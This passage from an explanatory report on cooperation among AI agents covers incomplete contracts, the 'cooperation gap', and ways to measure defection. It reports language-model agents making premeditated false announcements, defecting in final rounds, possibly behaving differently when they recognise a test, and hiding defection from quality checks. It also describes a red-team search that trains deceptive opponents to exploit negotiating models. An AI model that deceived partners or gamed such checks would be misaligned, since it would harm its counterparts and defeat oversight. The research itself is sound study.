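Walking away is dominant, so without a contract both agents get 0. A contract that charges an agent 1.5 for walking away makes doing the minimum dominant instead. The remaining choice, between hard work and the minimum, has the same payoffs as the running example. The minimum always yields 1 more than hard work, and the contract can't change this because its payments can't depend on effort that nobody can observe. Each agent therefore gets 1 instead of the 2 it would get if both worked hard.

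A complete contract would align an agent's behaviour with its principal's objectives in every possible state of the world, according to *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025). Economists call a contract incomplete when it falls short of this, as real contracts do for several reasons. Both parties may know what happened but be unable to prove it to an enforcer. Some events are too unlikely to be worth a clause, or too complex to describe. Enforcing a clause can cost more than it saves, and parties sometimes keep terms vague on purpose. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares these contracts to the objectives that developers give AI systems, which also leave out part of what the developers want.

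### The cooperation gap

The theorem on formal contracts described earlier, which guarantees the highest possible welfare, assumes that a contract can respond to everything that matters. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, study what happens when it can't. In their model the world can be in any of several situations, each with its own payoffs. A contract can distinguish some situations but not others, and it has to apply the same rules to those it can't tell apart. For any mechanism M, which may include fines, transfers, restrictions or recommendations, they define the cooperation gap as

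gap(M) = average over all situations of [highest possible welfare − welfare in the best equilibrium under M].

In the software project, the gap under the contract is 4 − 2 = 2.

A gap can also arise when a contract can depend on the agents' effort but not on their situation. Suppose the product is equally likely to have a security flaw or to run too slowly. Both agents know which problem it has, but the contract can't depend on it. Each agent can work on security, work on speed or do neither. Fixing the real problem is the hard work, which costs the agent 2 and is worth 4 to its partner. The other task costs 1 and is worth 2. The table shows what each agent gets if both choose the same task.

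| | Both work on security | Both work on speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Product has a security flaw** | 2 | 1 |
| **Product is too slow** | 1 | 2 |

If the contract pays equally for both tasks, the agents always choose the easier one, which is the wrong one, and welfare is 2. If the contract requires security work, welfare is 4 when there is a flaw and 2 when the product is slow. The average is then 3, which is 1 below the highest possible average. No contract that only moves money between the two agents can raise the average above 3.

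Huang and colleagues prove that the gap is positive for every mechanism that meets a condition they call strict incontractibility. They also show that the gap is at least the probability of the least likely situation times the smallest welfare loss from missing the best outcome. In the example, this minimum is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. But if the least likely situation had a probability of 1 percent and the smallest loss were 0.1 units, the guaranteed gap would be only 0.001.

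### What the theorem assumes

The condition is that, with positive probability, a situation arises in which the best outcome is not an equilibrium under the mechanism. The theorem follows because even the best equilibrium falls short in such a situation, and no other situation can make up the loss, since welfare can't exceed its maximum. The theorem therefore adds little to its assumption, and a designer needs to know when the assumption holds.

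Huang and colleagues write in the abstract that no "realistic" mechanism can remove the loss, while the version listed by the ICML conference has "common" instead. Neither word accurately describes which mechanisms the proof covers. They exempt settings where a contract can cover everything, and settings where transfers can be as large as necessary and depend on the right outcome.

The gap can be zero even when a contract can't tell two situations apart. In the security example, suppose a platform collects 2 units from each agent if the two work on different tasks, and 5 from any agent that works on neither. If the product has a flaw and the data agent works on security, the travel agent saves 1 by switching to speed but pays 2. If the product is slow and the data agent works on speed, switching to security is unprofitable for the same reason. The best outcome is therefore an equilibrium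 in both situations, and the gap is zero, although the platform never learns what was wrong with the product. Both agents choosing the easy task is also an equilibrium, but each then earns 1 instead of 2, so agents that can talk beforehand have a reason to avoid it.

This solution needs an outsider to collect the fine. A mismatch between the two tasks doesn't show which agent departed from the plan, and if each owed the other 2, the payments would cancel. The agents must also be unable to call off the fine afterwards, when both would like to.

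The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole made a more general version of this argument in 1999. They showed that if parties can forecast their payoffs and commit not to renegotiate, being unable to describe future situations need not leave them worse off. Huang and colleagues respond by citing other economists, who doubted that real parties can make such forecasts or keep such commitments. The doubt about commitments is weaker for AI agents on a platform that runs their contract as code, since the platform can refuse to let them cancel it.

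The theorem fits hidden effort better. Huang and colleagues prove that their condition holds when cooperation and defection leave the same evidence, because an agent then receives the same payment either way and keeps its gain from defecting. They also prove that it holds when the mechanism's payments are too small to outweigh that gain.

Effort usually leaves some evidence, however. Suppose a quality test fails 40 percent of the work done with minimal effort and 10 percent of the work done carefully. By the earlier condition for fines, (p − q)F must be at least 1, so a fine of 1 ÷ 0.3 = 3.33 is enough to make careful work worthwhile. Even a fairly poor test can therefore be enough, if the agents can afford to risk 3.33 units on a project that earns them 2 each. The theorem applies when effort leaves no evidence or when agents have too little to pay the fine.

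### Experiments with hidden effort

Huang and colleagues tested five language models on 30 prisoner's dilemma scenarios and 30 stag hunt scenarios in the style of *GT-HarmBench*. Each model played one-shot games against a copy of itself. In the 2×2 versions, each agent chose only whether to cooperate. In the 4×4 versions, it also chose high or low effort, which could not be observed or mentioned in a contract.

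The agents played without a contract, with one they negotiated but nobody enforced, or with one that a coding model turned into an enforcement program. The program could fine an agent, transfer payoffs or override a decision to defect, but it couldn't change the agent's effort. Some agents had instructions to maximise their own payoff, others had instructions to maximise the group's, and the rest had neither. The table shows how often the 4×4 games ended in the best possible outcome, averaged over the five models.

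| | Told to be selfish | No instruction | Told to be prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, no contract | 0% | 9% | 100% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, unenforced contract | 10% | 89% | 100% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, enforced contract | 39% | 87% | 100% |
| Stag Hunt, no contract | 15% | 28% | 100% |
| Stag Hunt, unenforced contract | 17% | 94% | 100% |
| Stag Hunt, enforced contract | 32% | 82% | 98% |

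Huang and colleagues found a cooperation gap under enforced contracts of 60 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma and 68 in the Stag Hunt. In the 2×2 versions, which do not involve effort, the gap was 16 points in both games and not statistically significant. Selfish agents with an enforced contract cooperated in 82 percent of the 4×4 prisoner's dilemmas but reached the best outcome in only about 40 percent. In the Stag Hunt, the figures were 98 and 32 percent. The contracts mostly stopped open defection, but the agents put in less effort instead.

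These gaps exaggerate the loss because the measure counts a near miss as a complete failure. In the prisoner's dilemma, selfish agents under enforced contracts earned 63 percent of the payoff that prosocial agents earned without a contract. In the Stag Hunt, they earned 87 percent.

The gap in the theorem is smaller still, because it depends on the best equilibrium, which in these games is nearly as good as the best outcome. Under Huang and colleagues' construction, the row agent in the running example receives the following payoffs once a contract has forced both agents to cooperate.

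| | Partner makes high effort | Partner makes low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 1.83 | 1.58 |
| **Low effort** | 2.00 | 1.50 |

Each agent does better by choosing the opposite effort level from its partner, so the two equilibria are the outcomes in which one makes high effort and the other low. Welfare is then 3.58, compared with 3.67 if both make high effort and 1.67 in the equilibrium without a contract. The theoretical gap of 0.08 is about 4 percent of the difference between those last two figures. Huang and colleagues derive the same gap for the Stag Hunt. Most of the measured shortfall must come from something else, probably from badly drafted contracts and from both agents making low effort.

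The middle column is also hard to reconcile with the claim that contracts can achieve little. Agents with no instruction reached the best outcome in more than 80 percent of games once they had a contract, even though it couldn't mention effort. In the prisoner's dilemma, Gemma 4 31B went from 0 percent without a contract to 100 percent with an unenforced one. Obedience may explain part of this, since the example prompt that Huang and colleagues publish includes an instruction to honour the agent's commitment. An owner who wants the best deal would more likely write a prompt close to the selfish one.

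### Fishing with enforceable rules

A second experiment tested contracts over many rounds. It builds on GovSim, a simulation in which language models share a resource that regrows unless they take too much. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced GovSim, found that all but the strongest models of the time exhausted the resource, and that even the best survived in fewer than 54 percent of runs. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), the agents elected leaders, which raised welfare by 55 percent on average.

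Huang and colleagues replaced the leaders with contracts. Five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. The fish they leave double each month, up to that capacity, so the agents can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 600 tons over 12 months. In a second version, the stock grows by a factor of 1.5 or 2.5, chosen at random, so no contract can fix the right catch in advance. The agents discuss rules every month and adopt any that at least three of them support. When contracts are enforceable, a program reduces any catch above the agreed limit to that limit.

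In the version with fixed growth, agents could have written the ideal contract in one line, but they seldom did. Compared with no contract, enforced contracts lowered the total catch by 28 tons on average, while unenforced ones raised it by 32. The enforced rules were often far too cautious. One group of GPT-4o agents limited each member to 1.5 tons until the lake recovered to 75 tons. With 74 tons in the lake, that rule allows a total catch of 7.5 tons, although the lake would still refill if they took 24. Agents also rarely updated such rules, renegotiating inefficient contracts in only 12 percent of the rounds when one was in force.

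In Huang and colleagues' study, selfish agents also caught less in total with enforced contracts than without a contract, although the lake lasted 8.3 months instead of 6.2. Reported efficiency fell from 0.84 to 0.65, but total catch is a better guide because the efficiency measure is biased against contracts. It compares the total catch with what the current stock could sustain each month, so a group that empties the lake in the first month gets a perfect score.

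The agents' poor drafting is a different problem from incompleteness, and better models may solve it. Random growth is a case of incompleteness, but enforced contracts lowered the catch there by only 5 tons, well within the margin of error.

Agents may also reject a rule that would work. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), agents in a similar fishery wrote laws as computer programs and voted on them. When the lake could feed all five agents, laws raised the share of runs in which nobody starved from 52.5 to 75 percent, though the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. When the lake couldn't feed everyone, laws made almost no difference. More expressive contracts would not have helped these groups, because agents often proposed to remove a member but passed only 1.6 percent of the proposals whose preview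 named one. In a controlled test, the same law won 8 percent of votes when the preview named its victim and 55 percent when the removal would come later.

### Prosocial agents as a remedy

Huang and colleagues propose to change the agents where contracts fail. They model a prosocial agent as one that maximises

own payoff + λ × welfare,

where λ measures how much it cares about the group. In the software project, an agent that switches from the minimum to hard work loses 1 and raises its partner's payoff by 2, so welfare rises by 1. It therefore works hard if λ is at least 1, which amounts to caring about its partner half as much as about itself. The same λ leads agents to choose the right task in the security example, because they can act on what they know even when the contract can't.

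Prosocial agents reached the best outcome in nearly every 4×4 game, with or without a contract. In the fishing simulation, replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the total catch by 120 tons and sustained the lake for four more months. Huang and colleagues also prove that if all agents have the same λ, prosociality never eliminates an efficient equilibrium that selfish agents already had.

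The experiments tested an extreme version of the remedy. The prosocial fishing agents were told that their reward was the whole group's catch, so they had no private interest that conflicted with the group's. It is unsurprising that they did well together, and the result is little evidence of how agents would behave if they gave some weight to others while still working for an owner.

The larger difficulty is a mixed population. Under the contract in the software project, a prosocial agent that meets a selfish one gets 0, and the selfish agent gets 3. If prosocial agents make up more than half the population, they do better than they would in an all-selfish market. But whatever the mix, an owner could gain 1 by switching to a selfish agent, as in the running example. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single selfish agent can make the fishery collapse and come out ahead of the others.

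Training can make this weakness worse. *Social Priors* (2026) trained models to be prosocial or antisocial and let them decide how much of $10 to send to another player. After seeing a record of three exchanges in which that player had exploited others' trust, both kinds sent nothing. After seeing ten, the antisocial models sent almost nothing, but the prosocial models sent $4.30, so more evidence of exploitation made the prosocial models less careful. The agents that Piche and colleagues trained to maximize the sum of both players' rewards were also easy to exploit.

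### How prosocial current models are

Huang and colleagues estimated λ for each model from its choices in the 2×2 games, played without a contract or an instruction about whose payoff to maximise. They assumed that a model picks the action it values more, with some random error, and found the λ that best explained its choices. The estimate was at least 4.1 for GPT-4o, 0.11 for GPT-5.4, and 0 for GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemma 4 31B and Grok 4.1 Fast. All but GPT-4o were far below the 1 that the software project requires.

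Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, found that how much a model appears to value a partner's payoff depends on how it is tested. They gave three open-weight models ten established tests of social and environmental preferences and five new ones, most of them simple choices about how to divide money. In these tests, the models valued a partner's payoff about as much as their own. When the same models played three social dilemmas against scripted partners whose rules they knew, they gave the partner's payoff almost no weight. Predictions based on the tests consistently underestimated how much the models would earn for themselves in these games.

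The estimates from the games are better evidence, because Abels and colleagues allowed for short-sightedness, habit and random error, any of which can look like selfishness. A model fitted to one game also helped to predict play in the others. Instructions changed behaviour a good deal. The average weight on the partner's payoff was 0.93 when AI models were told to care only about that payoff, and 0.05 when they were told to care only about their own. But the effect of instructions could vary between games. AI models told to care only about the environment gave it a weight of 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another.

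Other studies found more goodwill. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro and the DeepSeek models consistently pursued the collective good, even when this left them worse off, while o1-mini and o3-mini started out selfish and became more altruistic when they could read messages about social norms. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) classified GPT-5's written reasoning in a game about a shared resource as 90 percent prosocial in groups with a boss, but 65 percent self-interested in groups where a king held unchecked power.

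A single number such as λ may describe a model in one setting but be misleading in another. Gemma 4 31B had an estimated λ of 0, yet when it had a contract and no instruction to be selfish, at least 96 percent of its 4×4 games ended in the best outcome, which requires high effort that nobody could check.

### Can prosociality be verified?

Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could avoid exploitation by checking each other before they cooperate. An agent's source code or system prompt might show whether it has a prosocial instruction, and a community could turn away agents without one. This extends the idea of programs that read each other. As with those programs, agents must classify their partners correctly at least 75 percent of the time for an owner to do better with a prosocial agent than with a selfish one.

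A prompt telling a model to be prosocial is easy to read, but a later instruction could override it. If developers train prosociality into the model's weights instead, partners have to judge it from behaviour. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* proposes to work out which properties of agents lead to good outcomes and then measure them. Abels and colleagues' results suggest that these measurements should use real dilemmas, since all three models they tested seemed altruistic in simpler tests and then played selfishly. Those models weren't trying to deceive the testers, but an agent with something to gain might.

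Developers also disagree about whether to build such agents. *AI should be a good citizen not just a good assistant*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI should sometimes act for society's benefit unprompted. It also considers the objections that companies could use such behaviour to impose their own values and that broad goals could lead an AI to seek power. According to the essay, Anthropic's constitution for Claude allows some of this behaviour, while OpenAI's model specification prohibits its assistant from adopting benefit to society as an independent goal.

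A designer can accept that prosocial agents would do better together and still design for selfish ones. Tewolde doubts that agents told to sacrifice their own payoff would keep doing so under stronger pressure to perform. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, some of whom worked on *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, argue in slides for a 2026 workshop that aligned individuals are not enough and that groups of agents also need well-designed institutions.

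Repeated interaction can partly solve the problem of hidden effort, even among selfish agents. An enforcer must be able to prove that an agent did the minimum, but its partner only has to notice. In the software project, the partner receives 4 units from hard work and 2 from the minimum, so it can tell which the agent did even if it couldn't convince a court. If the two agents are at least 50 percent likely to work together again after each project, the threat of doing the minimum from then on is enough to sustain hard work. The contract prevents the agents from walking away, and the prospect of future projects gives them a reason to work hard. This fails when the partner can't see the effort either, for example when careless security work causes no trouble until years after the project. An agent's own concern for its partner is most valuable in those cases, but that is also when the partner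 would find that concern hardest to verify.

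## How defection and exploitation are measured

An agent can stop cooperating with a partner it suspects of careless work, but a platform that fines, rates or excludes agents has to justify its verdicts from records. The platform therefore needs a definition of defection that two people could apply to the same log and reach the same verdict. A payoff table labels each action as cooperation or defection, but real logs contain prices, delivery times and error rates, so someone has to decide which values count as defection.

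### A definition that needs a baseline and weights

One formal definition starts from a plan that assigns an action to every agent. Suppose agent i switches to another action while the others keep to the plan. It defects if

uᵢ(switch) > uᵢ(plan) and Σ wⱼuⱼ(switch) < Σ wⱼuⱼ(plan),

where uⱼ is agent j's payoff and wⱼ is the weight on it. In words, the agent gains and the weighted group loses.

In the running example, suppose the plan is mutual cooperation and the weights are equal. If the travel agent switches to careless work, its payoff rises from 2 to 3 and the total falls from 4 to 3, so the switch counts as defection. If the plan is mutual defection, neither agent can defect from it, because neither gains by switching. The same is true of any Nash equilibrium. An agent also can't defect when the total is fixed, so winning a customer from a rival doesn't count as defection.

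A platform has to apply this test to payoffs before it subtracts its own penalties. With a fine of 1.5, an agent that defects on a cooperator ends with 1.5 instead of 2. If the platform tested that lower payoff, the agent's action wouldn't count as defection, and the platform would have no grounds for the fine.

The usual objection is that the weights are arbitrary. The travel agent gains 1 and lowers its partner's payoff by 2, so the test clears it if its payoff is weighted more than twice as heavily as its partner's, and any accused agent can claim that its needs are more urgent. This is less of a problem when agents trade in a common currency, because the platform can measure gains and losses in money. Dropping the weights and checking only whether some other outcome was better for one agent and no worse for the other would clear a lone defector. The defector gets 3, the highest payoff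 in the table, so every alternative is worse for it.

Expectations are harder to handle than weights, partly because a log of actions doesn't show how likely an agent's partner was to cooperate. In the Stag Hunt from Baumann and colleagues' experiment, an agent gets 3 if both agents cooperate, 2 if it holds back while its partner cooperates, 1 if both hold back and 0 if it cooperates alone. Holding back raises the agent's own expected payoff if its partner is less than 50 percent likely to cooperate, but lowers the expected total if there is any chance the partner will cooperate. Therefore, an agent that holds back because it has good reason to fear its partner will do the same still counts as defecting, unless the partner was certain to hold back.

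### Counting actions

Most measures ignore expectations and count moves. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *M3-BENCH*, a benchmark of 24 games, include the rate at which an agent defects on a cooperator. One way to calculate it is

exploitation rate = rounds in which the agent defected and its partner cooperated ÷ rounds in which its partner cooperated.

In six rounds of the running example, the data agent defects once, in round 2, and the travel agent plays tit-for-tat. Each cell gives the action (C for cooperate, D for defect) and the payoff.

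| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Travel agent** | C, 2 | C, 0 | D, 3 | C, 2 | C, 2 | C, 2 | 11 |
| **Data agent** | C, 2 | D, 3 | C, 0 | C, 2 | C, 2 | C, 2 | 11 |

Each agent defected on a cooperator once in five opportunities, so both have an exploitation rate of 20 percent, although only the data agent defected first. The travel agent's retaliation rate, the share of its partner's defections that it answers with its own, is 100 percent, which Xie and colleagues score as a strength. The travel agent's defection in round 3 therefore counts against it in the exploitation rate but in its favor in the retaliation rate. Xie and colleagues avoid this contradiction by using the exploitation rate only in the one-shot game, where there is no earlier defection to answer.

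A platform that suspended any agent with a defection rate above 15 percent would suspend both the travel agent and the data agent. The travel agent could keep a clean record by not retaliating, but then it would end with 10 and the data agent with 13, more than the 12 the data agent would have earned by cooperating throughout. Retaliation reduces the data agent's total to 11, so the suspension rule would penalize the response that makes defection unprofitable.

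The platform could correct the measure by excusing a defection if the partner defected in the previous round. But if the data agent also played tit-for-tat, the two would take turns defecting from round 2 onwards, and the rule would excuse every defection after the first. The platform would also need to decide how long after a partner's defection retaliation is still excused.

Measures with the same name can also conflict. Affonso defines forgiveness as cooperating after a partner's defection, and Singh specifies that the cooperation must come on the next turn. Tit-for-tat scores zero under Singh's definition. Xie and colleagues count forgiveness only after the partner resumes cooperating, and tit-for-tat scores 100 percent under theirs. A buyer who compared published forgiveness rates based on different definitions could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

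Some measures take the partner's behavior into account. Singh uses a rating that gives more credit for cooperating with cooperative opponents, so an agent loses little by refusing to cooperate with a habitual defector. *SODE* (2026) measures how much an agent reduces its cooperation after a partner has exploited it. An agent that scores near or below zero keeps cooperating with its exploiter.

### Counting payoffs

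A platform that can't classify actions may still know what everyone earned. Xie and colleagues define an exploitation gap as

max(0, average of [own payoff − partner's payoff] − allowance),

where the allowance is the advantage that they accept as fair. In the six rounds above, the gap is zero for both agents. If the travel agent had ignored the defection, the data agent's average advantage would have been 0.5.

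Payoff gaps are a poor measure when the roles are unequal. In the trust game, if an investor holds back from a partner that would have split the return, the investor ends with 6 dollars and the partner with 2. The investor is 4 dollars ahead, but it would have had 10 if it had invested. Holding back hurt both agents, so it was a mistake or excessive caution, and the formal definition rightly doesn't count it as defection.

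For groups, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) introduced a set of measures that later work has borrowed. Efficiency is the agents' combined reward per time step. Equality derives from the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

equality = 1 − (sum over all pairs i, j of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) ÷ (2N × sum of all Rᵢ),

where Rᵢ is agent i's total reward, N is the number of agents and the sum counts each pair in both orders. Here is the result for the running example, with efficiency rescaled as a normalised payoff.

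| | Efficiency | Equality | Payoff gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One defects | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Both defect | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Low exploitation is a good sign only if efficiency is also high. If every agent in a market defects, outcomes are perfectly equal and nobody exploits anyone, because there are no cooperators left to exploit.

Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards. In a 12-month fishery, a group that empties the lake in the first month scores 1, and a group that fishes every month scores 6.5. But a group that catches almost nothing each month also scores 6.5, as some of Huang and colleagues' overcautious groups nearly did. *Cooperate or Collapse* adds over-usage, the percentage of catches that exceed the sustainable limit. This is the closest to a test that a platform could apply to individuals, since the other measures describe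 a whole group and don't show who caused a collapse.

### Comparing announcements with actions

Agents also leave messages, and a platform can check whether they did what they announced. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In each round, an agent privately wrote down its plan, announced an action to the group, read the others' announcements and then acted. The researchers calculated two rates:

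commitment breaking = actions that differ from the announcement ÷ all actions

premeditation = broken announcements that already contradicted the private plan ÷ all broken announcements.

In the games where models broke the most announcements, more than 90 percent of the breaches were premeditated. No model was consistently honest or dishonest across games. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in one game and broke 61.9 percent in another, while GPT-5.2 broke 15.3 percent in one and 96.7 percent in another. The premeditation figures depend on what the models wrote in their plans, which may not reflect how they reached their decisions.

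One of the games shows why lying is a poor proxy for defection. In the diner's dilemma, five diners split a bill equally, and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish. Each gets 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, but ordering the expensive dish is each diner's dominant strategy. Groups of GPT-5.2 and groups of Llama 4 Maverick broke 96.7 and 98.4 percent of their announcements about what they would order. The GPT-5.2 groups ordered the expensive dish and earned 2.00 each, while the Llama groups announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one and earned 2.99 each.

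Mixed groups of Claude and GPT-5.2, by contrast, became honest but kept defecting. At first both models announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they truthfully announced the expensive dish, and their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, while each still earned 2.00. A platform that excluded agents for breaking their word would have removed the cooperative Llama groups and kept agents that defected openly.

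Shi and colleagues measure exploitation by payoffs. A single Llama agent that announced first earned 0.82 a round among four GPT-5.2 agents, which earned 2.37 each. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62 each. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while the other models treat them as non-binding. Among copies of itself, though, Llama ordered the cheap dish even when the others announced the expensive one, which doesn't quite fit this explanation. It may simply prefer the cheap dish. But announcements probably had some influence, because Llama did worse when it announced last, after hearing the others.

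An agent's record of full cooperation can mislead if measurement stops too soon. Xie and colleagues describe a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which Kimi K2 Thinking cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the last. A judge model's score for self-interest in the agent's written reasoning rose well before the defection, from 34 out of 100 in the first three rounds to 63 in the next six. This is one selected game, and the theory of games with a known ending predicts the same defection without reference to the agent's reasoning.

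### Ratings that depend on the population

An agent's average payoff depends on its opponents as much as on its own strategy. The table shows a permanent retaliator, a constant defector and an unconditional cooperator playing the repeated running example with a continuation probability of 0.8. The first three columns give each agent's expected total payoff against each opponent, and the averages include each agent's games against copies of itself.

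| | Against retaliator | Against defector | Against cooperator | Average with one of each | Average with three retaliators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Retaliator** | 10 | 4 | 10 | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| **Defector** | 7 | 5 | 15 | 9.0 | 8.2 |
| **Cooperator** | 10 | 0 | 10 | 6.7 | 8.0 |

The defector ranks first when there is one agent of each type. Adding two more copies of the retaliator puts the retaliator first, although no agent's strategy has changed. A developer could climb a leaderboard by entering many versions of the same model.

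Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, propose a score that copies can't change, which Tewolde and colleagues report alongside average payoffs. Imagine a coordinator that draws a strategy for every player from a joint distribution. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player can gain on average by ignoring the draw and always using one fixed strategy. The rating of strategy a is

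rating(a) = average payoff from always playing a − average payoff from following the draw.

A strategy's rating is at most zero, and a rating closer to zero means a stronger strategy. Since a game can have many such equilibria, Marris and colleagues choose the one where players lose the most by deviating. Their algorithm minimizes the highest rating, fixes it, and repeats this for the remaining strategies.

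In the example, that equilibrium assigns retaliation to both players with probability 1/4 and constant defection to both with probability 3/4. A player who follows the draw averages 6.25. Always retaliating or always defecting averages 5.5, and always cooperating averages 2.5. Subtracting 6.25 from each gives ratings of −0.75 for the retaliator and the defector and −3.75 for the cooperator. Entering more copies of a strategy does not change these ratings.

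Because the retaliator and the defector tie, these ratings are a poor basis for deciding whom to exclude. Each strategy is the best reply to itself. Against a retaliator, retaliating earns 10 and defecting earns 7, while against a defector, defecting earns 5 and retaliating earns 4. The method mixes the two strategies until both earn the same against the mixture. The ratings measure whether a strategy does well against capable opponents, not whether it is good for the group. They also cover only the strategies entered, so an agent that rates well may have a weakness that none of them exploits.

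### Letting an opponent search for profit

To find such weaknesses, a tester can hold the agent fixed and train an opponent against it. The agent's exploitability is the profit the best opponent can extract. In the running example, an opponent can learn to earn 3 a round instead of 2 from an unconditional cooperator. Against the retaliator, it can't earn more than the 10 it gets by cooperating.

In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) automate this search for language models. A program writes variations of the opponent's instructions, plays each against the target, keeps those that earn the most and repeats. The search needs no list of known attacks and no judge of what counts as cheating, because it selects only on profit.

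The test games were an auction, a sale, a jointly funded project and a bargaining game. In the bargaining game, two agents divide 100 units, and each has costs of 30 if they agree. A deal leaves 40 units of profit to share, and either agent can walk away with zero. The table gives average profits over 20 games for each condition. In the last column, the target's prompt includes extra rules that the target wrote after reviewing its worst games.

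| Target | Opponent before search | Opponent after search | Target after search | Target with extra rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

Before the search, the two sides split the profit about evenly. Afterwards, all six targets lost money on average, although they could have refused every offer. Judging by its figures, GPT-5.2 walked away from about 7 of its 20 games and lost around 20 units in each of the others. A test against the untrained opponent would have missed these losses. The opponents mostly used false urgency, made-up procedures and misleading claims about how the payoffs worked, which a filter for standard prompt attacks might not recognise.

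The extra rules turned every loss into a profit, but every target still got less than half of the 20 units that an equal split would give. The targets also faced the same opponents whose games they had learned from. Wang and colleagues report preliminary evidence that most targets held up against newly trained opponents and that a minority needed more rounds of training.

Searching for opponents that profit from an agent gives a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, since a better search might find an opponent that extracts more. The measure also covers more than failure to return cooperation, because an opponent can raise its profit just by bargaining hard. That breadth is useful to an owner choosing an agent, but a platform deciding whom to punish still has to separate hard bargaining from deceit.

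### Whether simple games predict behaviour in deployment

Nearly all these measures come from stylised games. In *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* (2025), Cecilia Elena Tilli of the Cooperative AI Foundation argues that more tests using the prisoner's dilemma will reveal little about how advanced agents behave in real settings. Simple games differ too much from deployment, while in complex games it is hard to distinguish a cooperative agent from one that reasons well. Models react strongly to wording, and they have probably read about the classic games in training. They may also behave differently if they recognise a test. A model that pursues goals poorly may cooperate by accident, which could wrongly reassure people about later models that pursue goals well.

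The point about wording has strong support, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 mostly cooperated in Cobben and colleagues' stories but not in *CoopEval*'s neutrally worded games. The point about incompetence now has weaker support, because several recent models cooperate until a known last round and then defect, which is hard to explain as an accident.

Tilli instead proposes measuring the individual properties of agents that lead to good outcomes. Her list has 27 properties in five groups: basic motives, modelling of oneself and others, communication and commitment, handling of norms, and strategic ability. They include altruism, keeping commitments at a cost, judging whether others are trustworthy, and exploitability. For many of the properties, she separates what an agent can do from what it tends to do, since an agent may be able to deceive but rarely choose to.

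A narrow test can use many different tasks, so the wording of any one matters less, and it may be harder for a model to recognise as a test. But the approach assumes that a property measured alone will carry over to a real interaction, and in Abels and colleagues' tests altruism didn't carry over even to simple social dilemmas. Tilli accepts that the list of properties may omit or misdescribe something important, and would keep simulations to check whether the properties predict what groups of agents do.

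Xie and colleagues argue that simple games make failures easier to explain. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a researcher can tell whether an agent misjudged its partner, communicated badly or chose the wrong action, whereas in an open-ended environment many things go wrong together. Simple games also have known best answers, which let Wang and colleagues show that their targets had accepted deals worse than no deal. Such failures are informative even if the game is artificial, because an agent that accepts a loss when the arithmetic is this easy is unlikely to do better in a complicated negotiation. Success in a simple game is much weaker evidence of how an agent would do in a real market, where an opponent has many more ways to cheat.

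## When the measurement can be gamed

An agent has no reason to distort a measure that nobody acts on. Once a platform fines, pays or excludes agents according to the measure, an agent can profit either by behaving better or by making its record look better. A self-interested agent will choose whichever is more profitable.

### What hiding does to a fine

The basic condition for a fine to deter defection, (p − q)F ≥ g, assumes that an agent can't change the chance p that the platform catches it. Suppose that the data agent can spend m to lower this chance to p′, for example by dressing up a careless forecast so that it passes a quality check. A hidden defector gains g, spends m and expects to pay p′F, while an honest agent expects to pay qF for wrong findings. Deterrence therefore also requires

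(p′ − q)F + m ≥ g.

This arithmetic is simple, but it can greatly change the fine needed. Let g = 1, p = 0.8, q = 0.05, m = 0.3 and p′ = 0.1. The table shows what an agent expects in the running example when its partner cooperates.

| | Fine of 2 | Fine of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1.90 | 1.30 |
| Defect openly | 1.40 | −8.20 |
| Defect and hide it | 2.50 | 1.30 |

A fine of 2 deters open defection but leaves hidden defection as the best choice. To deter both, the fine must be at least (1 − 0.3) ÷ (0.1 − 0.05) = 14. Honest agents then lose 0.7 a round to wrong findings, out of the 1 unit they gain from cooperation. If the rate of wrong findings, q, were 0.01 instead of 0.05, a fine of 7.8 would be enough and honest agents would lose only 0.08 a round.

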